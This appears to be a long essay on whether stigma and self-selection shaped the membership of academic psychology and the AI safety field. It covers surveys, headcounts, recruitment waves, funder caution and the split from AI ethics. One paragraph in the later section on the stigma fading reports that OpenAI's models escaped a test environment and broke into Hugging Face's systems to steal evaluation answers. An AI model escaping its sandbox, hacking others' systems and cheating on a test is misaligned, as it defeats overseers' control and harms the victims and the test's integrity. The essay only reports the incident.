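Only 6% of respondents called themselves conservative overall. The share was 4% on social issues, but 10% on foreign policy and 18% on economic issues, and respondents overestimated how liberal their colleagues were on those last two subjects. Alignment researchers also misjudged some of their colleagues' opinions in AE Studio's survey.

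In the second survey, respondents rated how inclined they would be to treat conservatives or conservative-sounding work less favorably, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The table counts answers of 4 ("somewhat") or higher.

| Decision | Would do so themselves | Thought their colleagues would |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting a speaker to a symposium | 14.0% | 29.6% |
| Reviewing a paper | 18.6% | 34.2% |
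| Reviewing a grant application | 23.8% | 36.9% |
| Choosing between equally qualified job candidates | 37.5% | 44.1% |

These answers could matter a great deal if people acted on them. Suppose 37.5% of professors always prefer the liberal when two candidates are equally good, and everyone else chooses at random. One professor would pick the liberal 69% of the time, and a committee of five voting independently would do so 82% of the time. But exact ties are rare, and someone who is "somewhat" inclined to favor a liberal may not do it.

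People may also have misreported their intentions. Inbar and Lammers thought they were more likely to understate their bias than overstate it, because psychologists disapprove of discrimination. They took the higher figures respondents gave for their colleagues as support, but the same respondents had overestimated their colleagues' liberalism and may have overestimated their prejudice too.

Inbar and Lammers's survey didn't ask how people would treat liberal candidates or work with a liberal slant, so some of the bias it found may reflect an objection to politics of any kind in research papers. They replied that the more liberal respondents were, the more bias they admitted, which a general dislike of politics wouldn't explain. *The Liberal and Conservative Experience Across Academic Disciplines*, a later extension of their survey, put parallel questions about liberals to 618 faculty members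 on four California State University campuses. Parallel questions can show whether both sides are equally willing to discriminate. If they are, the larger side will still do most of the damage because it makes most of the decisions.

Conservatives reported a worse climate. On the same seven-point scale, their average for hostility was 4.7, compared with 3.7 for moderates and 1.9 for liberals. But only 17 conservatives answered, and the mailing list would not have included anyone already driven out of psychology by hostility.

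### Duarte and colleagues and their critics

In *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (2015), Duarte, Crawford and colleagues concluded that self-selection, a hostile climate and discrimination together made conservatives scarce in social psychology. They thought this scarcity harmed research on politically sensitive subjects.

In *It's finally out*, an abridged version of a paper he co-wrote, Jonathan Haidt (2015) reports that liberals or Democrats outnumbered conservatives or Republicans in academic psychology by four to one or less before the 1990s, and by about twelve to one some twenty years later. The change came as one generation retired and another replaced it. In the accounting above, this points to entry and exit, but not to moderates leaving in protest, since the people who left were mostly retiring.

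The history is imperfect because it combines surveys about party with surveys about ideology, and because its last figure covers only social and personality psychologists. By contrast, the share of all professors on the left was similar in two surveys decades apart. It was 46% in 1969, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Rise of Faculty Centrism* (2008), and 44% in Gross and Simmons's later survey. The later survey also found that centrism was gaining ground among professors under 35. Either newcomers had become more moderate or professors move left as they age, and we can't tell which from one survey.

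Duarte and colleagues accepted that liberals find academic careers more appealing. One reason they gave is that liberals tend to score higher on openness to experience, but the correlation is only 0.32, too weak to produce a ratio of twelve liberals to one conservative. If the public were evenly split and psychologists averaged 1.5 standard deviations above the public on openness, only a little over two-thirds of psychologists would be liberal. To reach twelve to one, they would have to average more than four standard deviations above the public. The philosopher Evan Charney argued in a commentary on the paper that the usual measure of openness is itself biased toward liberals. If so, even 0.32 is too high.

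A stable difference in personality also can't explain why the ratio roughly tripled in twenty years. Reputation could, because each new group of liberals makes the field look less welcoming to conservatives. Discrimination could too, because hiring committees become more one-sided as the field does.

On conversion, Duarte and colleagues cited studies that followed tens of thousands of students through college. The students' politics changed mainly under the influence of other students, and there was little sign that education itself moved them left. On closure, they cited experiments in which reviewers judged the same study less favorably when its hypotheses sounded conservative. Because the experiments varied only the politics, they are stronger evidence of bias than a survey of intentions. But they show bias against ideas, which a liberal proposing the same study would also have faced.

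The evidence on departures consists mostly of individual accounts. A former graduate student told Haidt that after the 2004 election, a professor sent an email each time a soldier's death in Iraq made the news, and publicly blamed the student for not supporting John Kerry. The student was leaving for a job in industry, which would look like an ordinary career change in a university's records, so we know about the pressure only from the student's account.

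The journal published 33 commentaries on the paper. Crawford (2015), in *Political diversity in social psychology*, reports that nearly all accepted that the field was politically one-sided, and that only two attributed this entirely to self-selection. He also saw a clear consensus that discrimination was a real obstacle, though most of the commentators didn't address that claim. People who choose to write about political bias in their field are also probably not typical of it.

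Some critics questioned the comparison. Benjamin Hilbig and Morten Moshagen pointed out that American Democrats are moderate by world standards, so a field full of Democrats isn't necessarily far left. John Hibbing and two colleagues argued that conservatives differ from liberals in temperament more than the paper acknowledged, and so have more reasons of their own to avoid social science. Gross and the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that they had seen no evidence that politically mixed disciplines generally produce better research. If they are right, the causes of the imbalance matter less for the quality of research than Duarte and colleagues believed.

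The hardest case to classify is a conservative student who would enjoy psychology but expects hostility and never applies. Keskintürk's surveys would record this student as preferring another career, and the mock applicants only test how departments treat people who write to them. Researchers could test how common such students are by giving randomly chosen undergraduates accurate information about how departments treat conservative applicants. If the information was reassuring and more conservatives then considered a doctorate, that would suggest some had stayed away because they expected closure, whether or not it existed.

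## What changed in AI safety as the stigma faded

Disapproval of AI safety began to ease around 2015 and fell much faster after ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so the field's history offers a rough test of whether ridicule made the founders alike. If it did, people who joined later should differ from them and perhaps also from each other.

The earlier model of joining makes this prediction more exact. Suppose the penalty was 3 for early recruits and 1 for recent ones. The average recruit's tolerance of disapproval would fall from 1.75 to 0.92 standard deviations above the public's average, but the variance within a group would rise only from 0.55 for early recruits to 0.62 for recent ones. Most of the field's added variation would come from mixing the two groups. If 400 people had joined at a penalty of 3 and 700 more at a penalty of 1, the variance across all 1,100 would be about 0.75.

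Traits that are only correlated with tolerance would change less than tolerance itself. If a political question split the public evenly and its answers had a correlation of 0.3 with tolerance, the early recruits would split 70 to 30 and the newcomers about 61 to 39. Researchers would need answers from about 400 people in each cohort to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the field had only about 400 full-time workers in 2022.

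### How far the penalty fell

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) updates an estimate of the field's size, putting it at the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. Between 2022 and 2025, by this estimate, technical research grew from 300 people to 600, while policy, governance and advocacy grew from 100 to 500.

The numbers are rough because the analyst looked at each organization's website, LinkedIn pages and publications, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess. Some of the growth may reflect better counting. The 2022 version estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016. The new version estimates more than 100 for the same year, partly because it assumes that every organization has always been its present size. One commenter took the repeated upward revisions as a sign that the current count is also too low, perhaps by 50% to 100%.

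The list is also broad, including the European AI Office, with 50 people, and the AI Now Institute, which mainly studies present harms and would probably not place itself in the same field as MIRI. Still, a researcher who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI. Even if all of them stayed, they would make up less than 3% of the 2025 total.

Interest in AI safety grew faster than employment in the field. Applications to the training program MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to a 2025 article in Transformer. The Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra told the magazine that safety was now a "super, super hot topic" and that universities had no trouble finding students for it.

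Governments also began to hire people and fund work in AI safety, so civil servants could evaluate dangerous AI systems as their job, without having to explain it to colleagues as an odd personal interest. The British, American and European bodies on the 2025 list employed about 135 people, or one in eight of the total, and none of these bodies existed before 2023. Grants from Britain's AI Security Institute come to about $159 million, and those from ARIA, a British research agency, to about $74 million.

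The clearest sign of the change is the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on July 28, 2026, the day it appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). All the signatories worked at companies building the most advanced models, and they outnumbered the people estimated to be working full-time on AI safety a year earlier.

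By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed the letter (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter asked for the means to slow AI development but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause.

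Employees risked little by signing such a letter when the head of their company had signed it, and at Anthropic refusing may have felt more awkward than signing. Most signatories also kept jobs that had nothing to do with safety. The letter therefore shows how acceptable it had become to worry about AI safety, but not who was willing to make a career of it.

It also came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to an evaluation. Sam Altman said afterward that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People who had never minded ridicule could have changed their minds that week because the danger looked more real.

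Concern about AI risk gained respect faster than the movement behind it. A 2026 Transformer article repeats a former Biden official's remark that Silicon Valley regards effective altruists as slightly to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. Recruits could now worry about AI without losing respect, but being close to EA or the rationalists could still hurt their reputations.

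### Four waves of recruits

Richard Ngo's division of the field into waves is the closest thing to a list of cohorts, though he warned that it relied on gossip and "fuzzy intuitions".

| Wave | When they joined | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Before about 2015 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Holden Karnofsky, Shane Legg, Anna Salamon |
| Old guard | Before about 2015, in support of the founders | Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Oliver Habryka |
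| Safety scalers | About 2015 to 2020 | Beth Barnes, Rohin Shah, Dan Hendrycks, Ngo himself |
| Newcomers | Since about 2020 | Leo Gao, Marius Hobbhahn, Jesse Hoogland |

Ngo named 11 founders, and only one of them, Salamon, is a woman. Their opinions were much less alike. Hanson spent years arguing against Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Karnofsky published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, before he became one of the field's main funders. Legg co-founded DeepMind to build the technology that Yudkowsky feared. These men were all willing to discuss superintelligence when it was embarrassing, but they disagreed about how dangerous it was and what to do.

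The founders' style of research has almost disappeared. MIRI specialized in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would behave. It stopped its technical research in 2024 and turned to advocacy, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford closed the same year. By my count of the organizations listed in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, about eight of the 604 technical workers in 2025 were in groups devoted to agent foundations.

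### Good, lucky or well connected

Ngo used to think the early rationalists had simply been lucky to be right about AI when most academics were wrong. He later came to think highly of the early recruits, so he favored ending mass recruitment and looking only for the very best people.

Even if the early recruits were more able on average, most of the field's best thinkers could still have joined later. Suppose there were 30 early recruits and 1,070 later ones, and the early group averaged one standard deviation higher in ability. If an exceptional thinker is someone at least 2.5 standard deviations above the later group's average, about two early recruits and between six and seven later ones would qualify. The early recruits would make up 3% of the field and nearly a quarter of its exceptional thinkers.

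The comparison also favors the early group because the founders people still discuss are those who stayed and succeeded, while the newcomers include many who will leave within a few years. Founders have also had more time to build a reputation.

People who replied to Ngo offered several explanations for the difference he saw. One said that taking AI risk seriously seemed to go with taking COVID seriously in February 2020, and suggested that the useful skill was setting aside the assumption that life will go on as normal. The same person admitted that this might just be pessimism, like that of economists who predict more recessions than occur. Another thought that newcomers with original ideas now get drowned out, or that money and social pressure push them toward mainstream views. In either case, the difference would not be due to a shortage of original people.

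A third person had run about eight retreats for some 60 people in 2022 and 2023. Among the participants he got to know well, he judged that only two understood the core ideas of alignment. He based this on how well they knew the concepts the founders had written about, so someone with good reasons to ignore those concepts would have failed his test.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer whom Ngo counts among the founders of AI safety, asked why it had fallen to "a bunch of kids/students" to start the field. Ngo replied that young people and outsiders usually start new fields, because older researchers are more attached to existing ideas and have much more to lose. Dai answered that established researchers had founded cryptography, game theory and the theory of computation, though he granted that those fields were narrower and more mathematical.

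Dai's examples include both young researchers and an established one. Alan Turing was in his early twenties when he described his computing machine, and Ralph Merkle did his first work on public-key cryptography as a student. But John von Neumann was already famous when he helped found game theory, and no one ridiculed him for it. Stigma could explain the contrast with AI safety, since endorsing a ridiculed idea put a professor's career at risk but carried very little risk for a student.

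Later events fit this explanation. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio declared their concern in 2023, and Bengio has since founded a safety organization, LawZero. However, both men had reputations that could survive some mockery, and both said their views had changed because AI had advanced faster than they expected. The field's members became more senior with their arrival, but it isn't clear from this whether respectability or evidence brought them in.

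### What the newcomers are like

The newcomers look much like the founders in gender balance. The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey were mostly recent recruits and overwhelmingly male. Ridicule of the field had faded considerably by the time they joined, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for the imbalance.

The field's politics have probably changed more, because policy work grew fastest. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2024 that most people in AI governance were personally left of center. If the founders leaned libertarian, newcomers with politics typical of Washington think tanks have shifted the field's average political views without adding many conservatives.

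New recruits also cluster around a few topics. Transformer's 2025 article describes a rush into mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of neural networks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Researchers in language processing complained that the new arrivals kept reinventing existing methods. Saphra and a colleague gave more mundane reasons for the rush in a 2024 paper, including free pizza, students' need for advisors, and funders' need for people to fund.

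As ridicule stops determining who joins AI safety, competitive admissions can also change the mix of people in the field. Applications to MATS grew about twentyfold while the field's staff didn't quite triple, and the program's admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Suppose a program admits the top 5% of applicants by a score that has a correlation of 0.3 with some other trait, such as a way of arguing. Those admitted will average 0.62 standard deviations above the applicant average on that trait. In the earlier model, a stigma penalty of 3 shifted such a trait by 0.53 standard deviations, so admissions committees can shift the field as much as ridicule did.

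Some newcomers come from very different backgrounds. John Sherman, a television and video producer from Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* in 2023. He now runs a nonprofit that explains the danger to the general public. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement but parted ways with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording. An organization could reasonably object to that remark whatever it thought of outsiders, so the episode is poor evidence that the field is closed to them.

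### Divided from AI ethics

The best quantitative evidence that AI safety remains separate from other fields concerns AI ethics, its nearest neighbor. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for terms typical of safety or ethics research, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers. They then labeled authors by the terms in their papers and mapped who had written with whom.

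One study found that 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same side of the divide, compared with about 51% if people had chosen co-authors without regard to side. Collaborations across the divide were therefore about a third as common as chance would produce.

But the two sides are harder to separate than this suggests, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. The published percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network fit together exactly if there are only two categories, so the calculation probably left out these mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side.

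Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of that dependence on a few people comes from how scientists collaborate in general, with a few prolific authors connecting everyone else.

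The study defines safety much more broadly than the people who used to ridicule it did. It labels 9,634 authors as pure safety researchers, about sixteen times the estimated number of full-time technical workers in the field. Many of these authors presumably work on problems that never carried a stigma, such as making image classifiers harder to fool. The study also leaves out forum posts and unpublished papers, where much of the work on loss of control appears.

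A gap between two fields is weak evidence about the variety within either, but it could help explain the politics of AI safety. If people on the left who worry about AI mostly join AI ethics, as Scott Aaronson's impression of the two fields suggests, safety will have fewer of them even without the stigma. The data start in 2020 and combine all years, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

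### Still a small circle

Transformer's 2026 article makes the broader complaint that people in the field still talk mostly to each other. In March 2026, a protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. The article also says that women are scarce in technical roles, although a 2025 poll found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men.

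One protest in one city is weak evidence, and the expert criticism the article cites comes from Euan McLean's interviews in 2023 and early 2024. The article does offer a reason for keeping outsiders at a distance that is unrelated to temperament. Early members feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence, so they preferred private meetings with researchers, executives and officials. Their fear had some basis, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

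Some people who once preferred this approach have abandoned it. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wrote a book for the general public, and in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. Soares spoke at the March protest. The founders could hardly have changed course so quickly if they were temperamentally unable to work with ordinary people.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a mass movement. He fears that a coalition formed around jobs, child safety and data centers would abandon the issue of extinction risk, and that a badly run campaign would waste the field's credibility as a source of expertise. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will act on AI anyway and will listen to whoever turns up. They disagree partly about the field's purpose. In the poll Transformer cites, existential risk ranked last among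 the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, so a field whose members resembled the public would probably work mostly on other problems.

### A funder that avoids strange people

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, thinks unusual people now face a disadvantage inside the field. In 2024 he complained that Open Philanthropy wouldn't support anyone it saw as a public relations risk, including people "who might say weird or controversial stuff". He wrote that "the original geeks are being thoroughly ousted" and couldn't think of anyone he credited with shaping the field who could still get Open Philanthropy's money.

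Habryka had a stake in the matter because Lightcone had lost funding. One safety researcher called his claim about the founders "obviously false", because many early researchers worked at AI companies or in government and didn't need grants. Habryka accepted that Carl Shulman, another of Ngo's founders, was a counterexample. Others agreed with Habryka about the funder's caution, and one said the funder had an intellectual monoculture.

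In a later podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka said that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose foundation Good Ventures supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, became more concerned about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024. After that, according to Habryka, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts described the episode as one-sided.

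Moskovitz had already discussed the cuts on the EA Forum. When Habryka guessed that they were about reputation and things that were "generally weird", Moskovitz called this basically right, then withdrew the remark because readers thought he meant only public relations. He said he also had limited time and energy, and didn't want to be responsible for work he couldn't stand behind. Good Ventures was leaving areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and he said it would still fund "a lot of weird things".

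Moskovitz objected that the rationalist community had come to welcome people with fringe opinions as long as they held at least one view that was both contrarian and true. Habryka replied that rationalists were very selective about whom they respected, but did not dismiss a person's views on one subject because of their views on another. If Moskovitz was right, the early culture rewarded contrarians, so their numbers would reflect the group's choices as well as outsiders' ridicule.

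Muehlhauser answered the wider criticism in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (November 2024). He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down most proposals for many different reasons, and that most outside guesses about those reasons were wrong. He also wrote that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental questions, including whether AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. He confirmed that Good Ventures considered itself the wrong funder for some right-of-center policy advocacy, but said the limits were much looser than Habryka had claimed.

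Muehlhauser thought promising conservative projects were in short supply, rather than money for them, because his team had searched for years and found only a few. But some conservatives may have expected rejection and not applied, as may also happen in academia. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and to research on the moral status of digital minds, one of the subjects it had dropped. A rise in good conservative applications after then would suggest that some people had stayed away because they expected rejection.

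Filtering out strange people can make a field as uniform as selecting for them. If a funder rejected the one-sixth of an otherwise ordinary group who were most tolerant of disapproval, the variance in tolerance among the rest would fall to about 0.63, and their average would be slightly below the public's. A stigma penalty of 1 leaves almost the same variance, 0.62, but an average well above the public's. If Habryka's complaint is accurate, we should therefore expect the field to be more conventional, not more varied.

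Companies may impose a similar filter. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, which affected what researchers chose to study. People who find it hard to keep quiet will find such a job harder.

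### Too many changes at once

Several other changes would have altered who joined AI safety even if people had gone on laughing at it.

| What changed | Whom it would attract |
|---|---|
| AI companies began paying several times a doctoral stipend | People with well-paid alternatives |
| Language models made experiments possible | People who dislike working without data |
| AI became visibly more capable | People who had found the case unconvincing |
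| Governments opened AI institutes | Civil servants and policy specialists |
| Training programs and careers advice expanded | People with no friends in the field |

Each change could make the newcomers more conventional than the founders, which the self-selection argument also predicts. Evidence that the newcomers were as unusual as the founders would count more clearly against the argument. The two groups' similar gender makeup is not such evidence, because they also came from similar disciplines.

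Company safety teams made the subject somewhat respectable from about 2016, while candidates for university jobs were reportedly still hiding their interest in 2021. Researchers could use this difference by comparing people who joined company teams and university groups in the same year, when both had seen the same advances in AI. If stigma affected who joined, the university recruits should have been more tolerant of disapproval, and this gap should have shrunk as universities came to accept the subject. Pay would also differ between the two groups, so the change in the tolerance gap over time would be more informative than its size in any one year.
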